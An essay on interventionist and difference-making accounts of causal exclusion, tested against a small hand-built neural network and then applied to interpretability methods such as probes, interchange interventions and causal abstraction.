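But a high-level value may have several realizers with different effects. High-density cholesterol protects against heart disease and low-density cholesterol promotes it, so raising total cholesterol can lower or raise the risk. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives two definitions of causation that treat such cases differently. On the weaker one, X causes Y if at least one intervention that changes X's value also changes Y. On the stricter one, X must have two values such that every intervention that moves X from the first to the second makes the same change in Y. Woodward mostly uses the weaker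 definition, partly because the stricter one seems to make many ordinary causal claims false, but does not regard either as more correct.

In the pairs network, the weaker definition is very easy to satisfy. The inputs can put (h3,h4) in three states, (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and a two-valued variable can separate any one of these from the other two. B2 separates (0,0). The variable L, which is 1 if h3 is larger than h4 and 0 otherwise, separates (1,0), and its mirror image separates (0,1). All three variables supervene on the neurons and pass the weaker definition, but only B2 passes the stricter one. If the first pair matches, changing B2 from 1 to 0 always changes C from 1 to 0, whichever realizer the researcher writes in, but changing L from 1 to 0 changes C only if the researcher writes in (0,0) rather than (0,1). B2's effect on C is therefore realization-insensitive, meaning that it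 would still hold if B2 had another of its nearby realizers.

### What the evidence can't decide

Baumgartner doubts that the examples of cholesterol and drugs support Woodward's revision. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its parts, and medical researchers assume a drug works through its chemistry, so neither example contains a second cause that could confound the result. Non-reductive physicalists think minds are different, and some hold that mental properties have causal powers of their own. If two properties had separate causal powers and neither supervened on the other, a careful experimenter would hold one fixed while testing the other. Baumgartner thinks someone still has to show why supervenience makes this precaution unnecessary.

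B2 is much more like total cholesterol than like a mind with its own causal powers, because the abstraction map defines it as a function of h3 and h4. So by Baumgartner's own reasoning, the neurons can't confound a test of B2. But this also means that B2 has its effects through the neurons, not in addition to them.

Baumgartner also has an objection that doesn't depend on these examples. It compares two causal diagrams of the pairs network. Both have arrows from the first hidden layer to the second and from the second to the score. One also has an arrow from B2 to the second hidden layer, while in the other B2 has no effects. Only an experiment that changed B2 while holding h3 and h4 fixed could distinguish the diagrams, and supervenience makes that experiment impossible. Every run of the network therefore fits both diagrams. Woodward's revised definitions still always favour the one with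 the extra arrow, so the preference can't come from evidence.

The preference might be a claim about the world, that a high-level variable is never idle when changing it goes along with changes in its realizers' effects. But that assumes what an epiphenomenalist denies. The preference might instead be a convention for drawing diagrams, which would be harmless but would not support the view that high-level causes exist. Baumgartner also notes that a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible would always leave B2 idle.

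In 2011 Woodward answered that it makes no sense to ask which diagram is true. For an interventionist, two diagrams differ causally only if they differ in what someone could bring about by manipulating things. These two don't, so they depict the same causal structure. In the 2022 paper, Woodward still rejects the requirement that an intervention on a high-level variable leave its realizer unchanged. Only an experiment that met this requirement could tell the two diagrams apart.

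Baumgartner raised the objection again in 2018. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, summarise it as follows: if an intervention may affect the outcome through both the mental variable and its realizer, nobody can tell whether the mental variable, the realizer, or both made the difference. Epiphenomenalism therefore remains possible.

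Woodward's answer seems better for a neural network. With a brain, someone might suspect that the extra arrow corresponds to an undiscovered process. The pairs network can't contain such a process, because its whole program is nine equations and both diagrams represent them all in the same way. A researcher who says that B2 causes the answer is describing what happens when someone sets B2, not claiming to have found an influence beyond the weights.

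This also answers Baumgartner's complaint that, under the revised definitions, a high-level variable directly affects only the first thing downstream of its realizers. B2 directly affects the second hidden layer, but changing B2 no longer changes the score when g1 to g4 are held fixed. The same is true of its neurons, h3 and h4, so the result is awkward only for someone who wants B2 to have powers that they lack.

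### Interventions relative to a model

Weslake agrees with Woodward that variables like B2 can be causes, but reaches this conclusion by restricting which variables may appear in the same causal model. It must be possible to set the variables in a model independently to every combination of their values. B2 and the pair (h3,h4) fail this requirement, since B2 = 1 can't occur together with (0,1). One model can contain B1, B2 and C, and another can contain the neurons and the score, but no model can contain both B2 and its realizers. An intervention on B2 must not reach the effect by a route that bypasses B2 in any model that contains the intervention, B2 and the effect. None of those models contains h3 and h4, so changing them violates no condition.

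Baumgartner had warned against a cruder version of this idea, in which an intervention has to avoid only the confounders in the researcher's chosen set of variables. A researcher could then ignore a confounder by leaving it out of the set. Suppose a shop cuts its ice-cream prices on sunny days, when people also sunbathe. If the set contains only prices, ice-cream sales and sunburn, the price cut counts as an intervention on sales, and ice cream is wrongly identified as a cause of sunburn. Weslake's version avoids this mistake because it covers every permissible model, including one that contains sunbathing.

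Weslake credits Elliott Sober with a parallel argument about probabilities. To test whether B2 raises the probability of some effect while holding (h3,h4) fixed at (0,1), we would need the probability of the effect given B2 = 1 and (h3,h4) = (0,1). That probability is undefined because the two conditions never occur together, so (h3,h4) can't be part of the background against which we test B2.

Dualists cannot use this defence. They think a mental state could change while everything physical stays the same, so mental and physical variables may share a model. If the physical variables in that model are sufficient for every physical effect, the mental variable makes no difference to those effects.

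Weslake also finds a case that interventionism seems to get wrong. The meaning of a pocket calculator's state depends partly on the physical state and partly on how people interpret it. With the interpretation fixed, changing the meaning requires changing the physical state, which can change the output. The definitions therefore count the meaning as a cause of the output, which it isn't. We can't avoid this by excluding variables that depend partly on something else, because that would also exclude real causes. Whether there is air around a match depends partly on oxygen and partly on other gases, and the same reasoning correctly counts air as a cause of the match's lighting. Weslake concludes that interventionists need to explain how these cases differ.

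The problem doesn't arise for B2, because h3 and h4 alone determine its value. The claim that h3 and h4 represent a match is more vulnerable, because whether they do depends on their connection to the inputs as well as on their activations, and the later layers receive only the activations.

### Loosening supervenience

Gebharter and Sekatskaya rebuild Baumgartner's argument without using any model that contains both a variable and its realizer. Suppose B2 causes C in a model with B1. If we replace B2 with the pair (h3,h4), the pair also causes C. Anything that sets B2 also sets the pair, so it affects C by two routes. Their definition of an intervention on B2 forbids changing any cause of C that is not on the route through B2, even if that cause appears only in another model, so no intervention on B2 exists. This version of the argument doesn't work against Weslake's definition either, because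 that definition disregards models that don't contain B2.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya propose to escape the argument by weakening supervenience, so that a physical state makes some mental states more probable than others without always fixing one. In their example, a physical variable has four equally likely states and a mental variable has two. The probability of the first mental state is 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, depending on the physical state. The physical state still constrains the mental state, because the fourth physical state rules out the first mental state. But the other three are each compatible with both mental states, so an intervention could change the mental state while the physical state stayed the same. They compare this weakening to the way philosophers once thought causation had to be strict and now often treat it as probabilistic.

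Strictly speaking, this gives up supervenience, because the high-level value could change with no change at the low level. It also conflicts with closure if the mental variable has physical effects, because a physical cause is not sufficient for an effect if the mental variable can still make a difference to it. Gebharter and Sekatskaya accept this, and suggest either giving up closure or holding that mental states cause only other mental states.

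The proposal doesn't help with B2, because h3 and h4 together determine its value with certainty. The relation looks probabilistic only if we overlook part of the realizer. Suppose that all sixteen inputs are equally likely and a researcher monitors only h3. When h3 is 1, the second pair never matches, and when h3 is 0, it matches with probability 2/3. The researcher could change B2 while h3 stayed at 0 and see the answer change. B2 would then seem to have an effect of its own, but the researcher would have changed h4. In a trained network, where a variable may depend on hundreds of neurons, a relation that looks probabilistic is more likely to mean that researchers haven't found all of those neurons.

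### The argument from causal Bayesian networks

Gebharter had earlier attacked high-level causes in a different way, using causal Bayesian networks. A network of this kind is not a neural network but a diagram of arrows between variables, together with the probabilities of their values. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, reconstruct the argument from two conditions on such diagrams:

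- The Markov condition says that once we know the direct causes of a variable, no other variable gives us more information about it, apart from the variables it affects.
- The minimality condition says that a diagram has no arrow that we could delete without breaking the Markov condition.

The argument extends both conditions so that an arrow can stand for supervenience as well as causation. We then draw arrows from the neurons to B1 and B2, which supervene on them, and to C, which they cause. This diagram already satisfies the Markov condition because the neurons screen off B1 and B2 from C: once we know the state of the neurons, B1 and B2 give no further information about C. Adding an arrow from B2 to C would be redundant and would violate the minimality condition, so on this argument B2 has no effects. Stern and Eva note that the argument doesn't assume that the low-level cause is sufficient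 for its effect.

We can check the screening-off claim in the pairs network. We assume that all sixteen inputs are equally likely and that the current input is (1,1,0,1). The table gives the probability that C is 1 given only the facts on the left.

| Known about the first hidden layer | Probability that C = 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| B2 = 0 | 1/2 |
| B1 = 1 and B2 = 0 | 0 |
| h1 to h4 are (0,0,0,1) | 0 |
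| All of B1, B2 and h1 to h4 | 0 |
| B1 = 1 and L = 0 | 2/3 |
| B1, L and h1 to h4 | 0 |

Someone who knows the neurons' values learns nothing more about C from B1 and B2, as Gebharter's argument requires. But the neurons' values also add no information about C once B1 and B2 are known. This holds for all sixteen inputs, and it also holds for the score and every neuron in the second hidden layer, because B1 and B2 determine all of them.

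So the neurons screen off B1 and B2 from C, and B1 and B2 also screen off the neurons from C. The two conditions on diagrams therefore also permit a rival diagram, in which arrows still run from the neurons to B1 and B2, but the arrows to C come from B1 and B2 instead of from the neurons. Each diagram has four arrows if we treat each pair of neurons as one variable, and removing any arrow from either diagram would break the Markov condition. Gebharter's argument rules out the rival only because it starts with the arrows from the neurons to C already in place.

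That step is easy to defend for a neural network, because the weights lead from h3 and h4 to the next layer. Forcing the neurons into states that no input produces also supports treating them, rather than B2, as the cause. If a researcher sets h4 to 0.5 on the input (1,1,0,1), the score falls from 0.01 to 0.005 even though h3 and h4 are still unequal. But the case against B2 then depends on the wiring, or on states the network never enters by itself, not on B2's failure to add information.

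The two directions of screening off also differ in how much we learn from them. B2 is a function of h3 and h4, so it was certain to add nothing once we knew their values. The same is true of L and every other function of the neurons, whatever the weights are. But the neurons add nothing to B1 and B2 only because the weights treat h3 and h4 alike. If we replace B2 with L, the neurons do add something, as the fall from 2/3 to 0 shows.

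### Stern and Eva's reply

Stern and Eva accept that a diagram can leave B2 without effects, but deny that this settles whether B2 has any. They use an example from Germund Hesslow. Contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly. Pregnancy also raises the risk, so the pills lower it indirectly by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancel exactly, taking the pill and getting thrombosis are uncorrelated, and a diagram of just those two variables has no arrow. The pill still causes thrombosis, and the arrow appears when we add pregnancy to the diagram.

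Similarly, in the pairs network, knowing B2 alone leaves the probability of C = 1 at 1/2, so a diagram of only B2 and C has no arrow. When we add B1, the Markov condition requires one. Stern and Eva conclude that X can be a cause of Y if it affects Y in at least one adequate diagram, even if it doesn't in others.

Whether B2 is a cause then depends on which diagrams are adequate. The usual rule is that a diagram must include every common cause of its variables. Leaving out h3 and h4 doesn't break this rule, because they realize B2 rather than cause it. In the diagram of B1, B2 and C, B2 causes C. A defender of exclusion could extend the rule to anything that two variables both depend on, whether by causation or by supervenience. The neurons would then have to go back in, and B2 would again have no effects. Stern and Eva leave open which rule is right, but argue that someone who believes in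 high-level causes can consistently keep the usual one, so the exclusion argument doesn't force anyone to give up that belief.

One attraction of the extended rule is that it deals with variables such as total cholesterol. Someone with 80 units of high-density and 120 of low-density cholesterol has a much higher risk of heart disease than someone with the amounts reversed, although both totals are 200. Stern and Eva therefore offer a compromise. Roughly, a diagram may leave out a realizer if the high-level variable screens it off from the other variables. Total cholesterol fails this test because its parts still matter once we know the total. If we consider only inputs whose first pair matches, B2 passes and L fails.

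The compromise may still be too strict for most of science. Economists think productivity affects growth, but productivity depends on hours worked and the value of the output, and it probably doesn't completely screen them off from growth. Stern and Eva are sympathetic to this objection and suggest that some violations may be worse than others. The same difficulty arises for trained networks if the realizers of a variable are only roughly interchangeable.

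### Conditional irrelevance

In Woodward's terms, h3 and h4 are "conditionally irrelevant" to the answer given B1 and B2. A low-level detail is conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing it can change the effect, but not while the high-level values stay the same. In the pairs network, changing h3 and h4 can change the answer, but swapping one realizer of "differs" for the other never does. Conditional irrelevance concerns what happens under interventions, so an experimenter can test for it by swapping realizers.

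This relation holds in one direction only. B2 can't vary while h3 and h4 stay the same, so we can't ask what would happen if it did. But (h3,h4) can vary while B2 stays at 0, and when it does, nothing downstream changes. The probabilities in the table look symmetrical because they are the same whether a variable can't vary or varies without effect.

Woodward thinks that conditional irrelevance justifies high-level explanations, and that talk of "levels" is only a way of claiming conditional irrelevance in particular cases. *Autonomy generalised* develops the idea and allows for partial autonomy, in which some low-level details matter and others don't. As Weslake observes, Woodward doesn't require conditional irrelevance for causation. L can therefore still be a cause of C on the weaker definition, but anyone who used L to explain an answer would also have to say which realizer L had.

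Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on the effect in question. Stern and Eva give the example of jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The difference between them matters to whether a piece of jade will scratch a steel nail, but not to the price of jewellery among people who don't know there are two kinds.

The pairs network has a case like this if its inputs can be any real numbers. Suppose the first pair matches and the second differs by d, so the score is 0.01 × d. B1 and B2 no longer determine the score, so the activations of h3 and h4 are relevant to it. They are still irrelevant to the answer, because any positive score means no. If both pairs differ, the sizes of the differences can affect the answer too, but only when one difference is tiny compared with the other.

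## Difference-making accounts that can exclude the neurons instead

On Woodward's account, B2 and the neurons h3 and h4 can all be causes of the same answer. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, defend a stricter account on which a high-level variable can be a cause while its realizer is not. B2 would then exclude the neurons, which reverses Kim's conclusion.

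### Two conditions for making a difference

List and Menzies say that the presence of a property F makes a difference to the presence of a property G if and only if two counterfactuals are true:

- If F were present, G would be present.
- If F were absent, G would be absent.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of at least 150 mg and at no lower dose, and a patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg is more than 50 mg and doesn't cure anyone. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because a patient who didn't take exactly 150 mg might have taken 200 mg and still recovered. "At least 150 mg" meets both. The conditions therefore rule out causes that are too general or too specific for their effects, a requirement the philosopher Stephen Yablo called proportionality.

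List and Menzies adapt David Lewis's method for deciding whether a counterfactual is true. They rank a system's possible states by their similarity to its actual state. "If F were absent, G would be absent" is true if G is absent in all the nearest states without F. Unlike Lewis, List and Menzies let other states tie with the actual state as the nearest. Without such ties, the first condition would hold automatically whenever F and G were both present, so it could not rule out "more than 50 mg".

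Kim's exclusion principle is stated in terms of sufficient causes, but List and Menzies argue that a sufficient condition need not be a cause. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is certain not to get pregnant, but the pill makes no difference. List and Menzies therefore restate the principle as the claim that a property and its realizer never both make a difference to the same effect. The restated principle excludes the high-level property if the realizer makes a difference (upwards exclusion), and the realizer if the high-level property does (downwards exclusion).

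Kim would reply that he understands causation as production, not difference-making. List and Menzies answer that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whose notion he adopts, explains what production is. If it means only that the effect would follow under many background conditions, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not getting pregnant.

### When a property and its realizer are both causes

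The restated principle is true of some systems and false of others. Let F be a high-level property and F* its actual realizer, so that every state with F* also has F. Suppose F makes a difference to G.

F* then meets the first condition. The actual state has both F and F*, so the nearest F states and the nearest F* states are all in the group of states that tie as nearest to the actual one. Every F state in that group has G, and every F* state is an F state, so every F* state in the group has G.

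The second condition concerns the nearest states without F*. Any of these that also lack F are among the nearest states without F, because every state without F is a state without F* and so none can be nearer. G is absent from them, since F makes a difference to G. In the rest, F has some other realizer. If there are no such states, or G is absent from all of them, F* also makes a difference and both properties are causes. If G is present in even one, F* fails the second condition and F excludes it.

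List and Menzies call F's effect on G realization-sensitive in the first case and realization-insensitive in the second. Upwards exclusion instead requires a case where F* makes a difference and F doesn't. For example, a croupier's exact hand movement determines whether a roulette ball lands on red or black, but the general type of movement does not.

If causes are difference-makers in this sense, we have to find out what would happen in particular nearby states to know whether the restated exclusion principle holds. The meaning of "cause" doesn't settle it, although Kim thought the original principle was close to true by definition.

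### Which network state is nearest?

In the pairs network, the first pair of the input (1,1,1,0) matches, and we hold that fixed. Let F be "the second pair differs", F* the pattern (h3,h4) = (1,0), and G the answer no, or C = 0. F makes a difference to G however we measure similarity, because the answer is no whenever the second pair differs and yes whenever it matches.

Whether F* makes a difference depends on which state without it is nearest. Without F*, (h3,h4) is either (0,1), which gives the answer no, or (0,0), which gives yes. If (0,1) is nearest, the answer would still have been no, so F excludes F*. F also excludes F* if the two states are equally near, because the second condition requires the answer to change in every nearest state. If (0,0) is nearest, F* makes a difference too, and both F and F* are causes.

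Several reasonable measures of similarity disagree about which state is nearest.

| Distance from the actual state | To (0,0) | To (0,1) | Is the pattern (1,0) a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input digits flipped | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Neurons changed in the first hidden layer | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Largest change in any neuron of that layer | 1 | 1 | No |
| Neurons changed in the whole network | 5 | 4 | No |

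The last row has this result because moving to (0,0) also changes g2, g4 and the score, whereas moving to (0,1) changes nothing after the first hidden layer. That measure is questionable because it treats states as more similar partly for having the same effect, and the effect is what we are testing. Counting flips has the opposite bias in this network. Any one flip changes the answer, so a state with the same answer is never one flip away.

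The table also shows that "realization-sensitive" can be a misleading label. List and Menzies explain it as meaning that small changes in how F is realized would remove the effect. When we count flips, F's effect on the answer qualifies as realization-sensitive, even though replacing (1,0) with (0,1) doesn't change the answer. It qualifies because (0,1) is two flips away from (1,0), while a match is only one flip away.

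If the inputs can be any real numbers, the exact pattern is easy to exclude, because lowering x3 from 1 to 0.999 changes (1,0) to (0.999,0) and the answer is still no. But the neurons still make a difference through the looser property "h3 is larger than h4", because the nearest state without it is (0,0). Activations in trained networks also vary almost continuously, so excluding one exact pattern in such a network would not show that a high-level variable had displaced its neurons in general.

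### Can anything fix the measure?

List and Menzies think it is natural to treat another realizer as nearest. Researchers in sciences such as psychology usually look for causal claims that hold however the cause is realized, and List and Menzies follow Woodward in holding that the variations to consider depend on context and discipline. For example, geneticists usually require a gene's effect to persist when the environment changes. By that standard, a researcher who wants to know which algorithm the network runs can treat (1,0) and (0,1) as equally good versions of the same state, and will find that B2 excludes the pattern. An engineer who asks which small change to the input would have reversed the answer will judge nearness by counting flips, and will find two causes. The researcher and the engineer agree about every weight and activation, so whether exclusion holds depends partly on what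 someone wants to know.

Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, doubts that our judgments depend on similarity in this way. One of List and Menzies's main examples is Yablo's pigeon, which pecks at all and only red things and has just pecked at a crimson patch. They say that the patch's redness caused the peck and its being crimson did not, because if it had not been crimson, it would have been another shade of red. But the story doesn't specify what colour it would have been. Weslake thinks we would make the same judgment if we learned that the patch would otherwise not have been red.

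Jäger (2021) turns this into a counterexample in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*. Scientists put one crimson disk and one blue disk in a box and draw one at random. They draw the crimson disk, and the pigeon pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue and the pigeon would not have pecked. Crimson therefore meets the conditions for being a cause, though the exact shade seems as superfluous as before. The case has the same structure as the pairs network when (0,0) is the nearest alternative.

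Jäger also objects that List and Menzies don't explain how many states tie with the actual one. If we no longer hold the first pair fixed and instead count every input one flip away from (1,1,1,0) as tied with it, then one of the tied inputs is (0,1,1,0), where the second pair still has the pattern (1,0) but the answer is yes. F and F* then both fail the first condition, so neither is a cause. Jäger argues that ordinary speech doesn't help us choose which states tie. If Anna bets that the light would come on if she flicked the switch, and she flicks it and the light comes on, she wins the bet even if the wiring was so bad that the light could easily have stayed off.

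Jäger's own account avoids these problems by testing whether the effect requires the realizer. We remove the realizer but keep a more general property that came with it, and see whether the effect disappears. If we remove (1,0) but keep "the second pair differs", only (0,1) is left and the answer is still no, so the answer doesn't require (1,0), whichever state is nearest. A cause must also be enough for its effect, meaning the effect requires nothing more specific. On these definitions, a property and its realizer can never both be causes, because if the property is enough, the effect doesn't require the realizer. The restated exclusion principle is then always true, but it no longer favours the lower level.

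This repair also needs a restriction. If the pigeon also pecks at worms, we could remove redness but keep "red or with a worm attached", and the pigeon would still peck. Jäger therefore disregards "badly disjunctive" properties, which he suggests are much less natural than the alternatives they combine. This restriction is hard to apply to the pairs network. If we remove "the second pair differs" but keep "at least one pair differs", the first pair must differ, and the answer is still no. "At least one pair differs" seems fairly natural, so B2 avoids exclusion only if we hold the first pair fixed.

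### One neuron at a time

Interventionists don't need to rank states. Weslake points out that they require only that some alternative value of the cause would change the effect, whereas proportionality requires that every relevant alternative would. The two requirements are equivalent for a variable with two values, but (h3,h4) has three. On the input (1,1,1,0), setting h3 to 0 and leaving h4 alone lowers the score from 0.01 to 0 and changes the answer to yes. The neuron h3 is therefore a cause, and so is the pattern (1,0), whether or not (0,1) would have given the same answer.

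Weslake argues for the weaker requirement with the example of a houseplant that dies without water, lives with a moderate amount and dies with too much. If the plant gets no water and dies, the lack of water surely killed it. But the stricter requirement implies that the lack of water didn't kill it, because too much water would also have killed it. The states (1,0), (0,0) and (0,1) follow the same pattern, giving the answers no, yes and no.

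Someone who insists on proportionality could say that the cause of a plant's death was "either no water or too much", but Weslake doubts that this disjunction is a cause. B2 looks like a better candidate for a cause because (1,0) and (0,1) have the same effect on every later neuron, whereas drought and flooding harm a plant in different ways.

We can also state the facts as contrasts, as Weslake does for the plant. The pattern's being (1,0) rather than (0,0) caused the answer "no", but its being (1,0) rather than (0,1) did not. This records what is superfluous about the exact pattern while still allowing the neurons to be causes.

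It seems better to say that the pigeon pecked because the patch was red than because it was crimson. Weslake thinks both claims are true, but that the first is a better explanation. It gives more information about how the pecking depends on colour, applies to more possible cases, and would still explain the peck if the shade of red had been different. On this view, proportionality helps us choose between true causal claims and does not make the others false. In experiments by Blanchard and colleagues, participants were generally willing to count both a multiply realized property and its realizers as causes, which fits Weslake's view better than it fits downwards exclusion.

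### Shapiro's dilemma about realizers

List and Menzies's other main example comes from research at Caltech, where Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes intentions to reach for things. A program used the recordings to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The intention corresponds to the neurons' overall firing rates, which many different sequences of individual firings can produce. List and Menzies conclude that the intention caused the reach and the particular sequence of firings did not.

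Shapiro (2011), in *Manipulações Mentais e o Problema da Exclusão Causal*, a Portuguese translation of *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion* (2012), argues that multiple realization is irrelevant here. The different sequences produce the same reach because they share an overall firing rate, so the rate, not any particular sequence, realizes the intention. Because the rate changes whenever the intention changes, the intention can't exclude it.

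The pairs network supports this half of the argument. Both realizers of "differs" have h3 + h4 = 1, and the next layer responds only to that sum. "Differs" can exclude the exact pattern (1,0), but it can't exclude the sum, because "differs" holds for exactly the inputs that make the sum 1. List and Menzies can still say they have excluded the pattern that Kim would name as the cause. But if the sum counts as a low-level property, the network has a low-level cause, and there is little reason to think B2 is anything other than that sum under another description.

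Suppose instead that the realizers share nothing of this kind. Shapiro then asks why a second realizer should appear, as if by magic, whenever the first is missing. In the pairs network it wouldn't, because h4 stays off when we turn h3 off. List and Menzies could answer that they are deciding which alternatives to compare, not predicting that a backup will switch on. Their account would then not need a backup, but the problem of how to choose the alternatives would return.

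Shapiro also claims that the theorem is contradictory, but he misreads List and Menzies. He takes them to say that exclusion runs upwards when a causal relation is realization-sensitive and downwards when it is realization-insensitive, which would leave no case where both properties are causes. On their definitions, a causal relation is realization-sensitive exactly when both properties are causes, and upwards exclusion occurs only when the high-level property makes no difference.

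### The conflict with closure

If an intention excludes its neural realizer, the resulting movement seems to have no physical cause. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, argue that this violates the closure principle, which List and Menzies need in order to remain physicalists. They consider three possible responses to this problem and reject them all.

One response is to accept the conflict, as Menzies does in a later paper, where he says that physical effects need not always have physical difference-makers. Bermúdez and Cahen reply that physicalists believe in closure because physicists have never had to look outside physics to explain a physical event, and that anyone who gives up closure has lost the main reason to be a physicalist.

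Another option is to weaken closure, so that every physical effect needs only a sufficient physical condition. Weslake notes that List and Menzies can accept this version. It certainly holds in a neural network, because the equations make each layer sufficient for the next. Bermúdez and Cahen object that a condition explains an effect only if the effect would not have happened without it, and an excluded realizer fails that test. But their objection again assumes the stricter kind of difference-making. By Weslake's standard, the pattern (1,0) helps to explain why the answer was no, because changing it to (0,0) would have made the answer yes.

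The remaining option is to say that mental causes are always realization-sensitive, so that the realizer is a cause as well. Bermúdez and Cahen say this rules out multiple realization, at least in the actual world and nearby ones. The pairs network is a counterexample to their claim if we measure the distance between states by counting flips. Both (1,0) and (0,1) realize "differs", and both occur in the same network on ordinary inputs. But each is one flip from (0,0) and two flips from the other, so the realizer and the high-level property are both causes.

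The network also has a low-level difference-maker one layer later. When the first pair matches, g1 to g4 are (0,1,0,1) if the second pair differs and all 0 if it also matches. Only one pattern in that layer realizes "differs", so no other realizer could replace it. This would satisfy someone who wants every answer to have some low-level cause, but not Kim, whose version of closure requires a low-level cause at the same time as B2. In the first hidden layer, the best candidate is again the sum h3 + h4.

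### Variables defined by their role

Realization-insensitivity may also be rarer than List and Menzies suppose. Many philosophers of mind are functionalists, who define a mental property by its causal role. They might define pain, for example, as the property of being in some state that injury causes and that makes the person wince and withdraw. In *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, Rellihan argues that such properties fail two tests that Woodward sets for high-level causes.

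One test is whether we can set the cause and the effect independently, which is doubtful if the cause is defined in terms of the effect. The other is conditional irrelevance, which is stricter than realization-insensitivity because it requires every realizer to have the same effect. Multiple realization doesn't guarantee this, because states that fill the same role may differ in their effects.

Role properties face a further difficulty with conditional irrelevance. The state that fills a role, such as the firing of certain nerve fibres, does so only because of how the rest of the system is connected. If we break a connection that the role requires, the state no longer fills the role but may still produce its other effects. Karen Bennett replies that a state needs the background connections to have its effect. Rellihan answers that this is rarely true in a network, where breaking one connection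 usually leaves distant regions working as before.

We can make such a break in the pairs network. Suppose a researcher defines a variable as "whatever state records whether the second pair matches and is then compared with the first pair". If we delete the two weights from h1 and h2 to g1, the network always answers yes when the first pair differs, so it no longer compares the pairs and nothing fills the role. But on the input (1,1,1,0), h1 and h2 are both 0, so deleting the weights changes no activations. The states of h3 and h4 that used to realize the variable still control the answer there, since changing (h3,h4) from (1,0) to (0,0) changes it from no to yes.

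This objection does not apply to B2 because the abstraction map defines it by whether h3 and h4 are equal, not by what the rest of the network does with them. It may apply to other variables, since researchers often name part of a network after what it does. Rellihan grants that a variable can fail conditional irrelevance and still be a cause on Woodward's weaker definition, but it then makes no causal contribution independent of its realizers.

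## What intervention experiments show about variables in trained networks

We know that the pairs network uses B2 because Geiger, Harding and Icard chose its weights so that it would. In a trained network, a learning algorithm sets the weights, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether the network contains a variable like B2 and whether its later layers use it.

### Variables that are readable but unused

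Researchers often start with a probe. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a successful probe shows that a network's task requires the variable. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read tense from the network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary sentences and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. In networks trained on ordinary sentences, probe accuracy fell from 82% to 61% when the word vectors started out random.

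That experiment concerns what the task requires, and nobody changed the tense information to see what would happen. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the effect of such a change is certain. Its network adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden neuron holds i + j, another holds i + j + k, and a third holds k, but only the second has a nonzero weight to the output. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first neuron, but changing that neuron does not affect the output.

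They then compared probes with interchange interventions on BERT, a language model from Google, after training it to judge the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT got 88.5% of the test questions right. The natural algorithm for this task works out the relation between corresponding phrases and then combines the results. Probes could read the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location tested, but interchange interventions changed the answer as the algorithm predicts at only a few of those locations.

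In 2026, researchers reported the same gap in larger models. Tiwari and colleagues measured it for their truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B, another Google model, which they had told to answer falsely. They ranked the model's features by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing those that ranked high on both.

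*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that a probe can succeed without finding the variable. It may pick up something that correlates with the variable, or exploit noise if it is powerful enough. Even when a concept matters to a model, the direction that best detects it may not be the one that best changes the model's behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this for truthfulness and sentiment, and found that the two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

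A failed intervention can also mislead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to change the answers of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers, by pushing its activations in a direction taken from a probe. As a check, the researchers applied the same push at the point where the model gives its answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, so the method could not have shown whether the variable was in use. In an exploratory follow-up, the influence of one layer's state depended on which effect the researchers measured. Replacing the whole state strongly affected which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but it changed the final answer in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no intervention.

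### The definition of causal abstraction

To judge an intervention, we need to know what should happen if the network really does use the variable. Causal abstraction provides this standard. It requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result upward gives the same result as translating the intervention upward and then performing it on the high-level model. As an equation:

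τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

L is the low-level model, H is the high-level one, and i is an intervention on L. Run gives the final values of all of a model's variables. The abstraction map τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω translates.

The earlier interchange intervention on (1,1,0,1) satisfies this equation. It makes the network's score 0, which τ translates into C = 1. Under ω, the intervention translates into setting B2 to 1 in the circuit, which also gives C = 1.

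In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable's value depends only on its own group of low-level variables. The groups cannot overlap, but some low-level variables may belong to none. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that we can build any abstraction of this kind in three steps. In the pairs network, we first drop g1 to g4. We then merge h1 and h2 into one variable and h3 and h4 into another, each with three possible values. Finally, we merge the values (1,0) and (0,1) into "differs".

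The last step matters for the worry about total cholesterol, that we can often carry out one high-level intervention in several low-level ways with different effects. Setting (h3,h4) to (1,0) and setting it to (0,1) are different interventions on the network, but ω translates both into "set B2 to 0". The equation must hold for each, so both must give the same value of C. A variable fails if its realizers have different effects on C, as happens with the variable that records only whether h3 is larger than h4.

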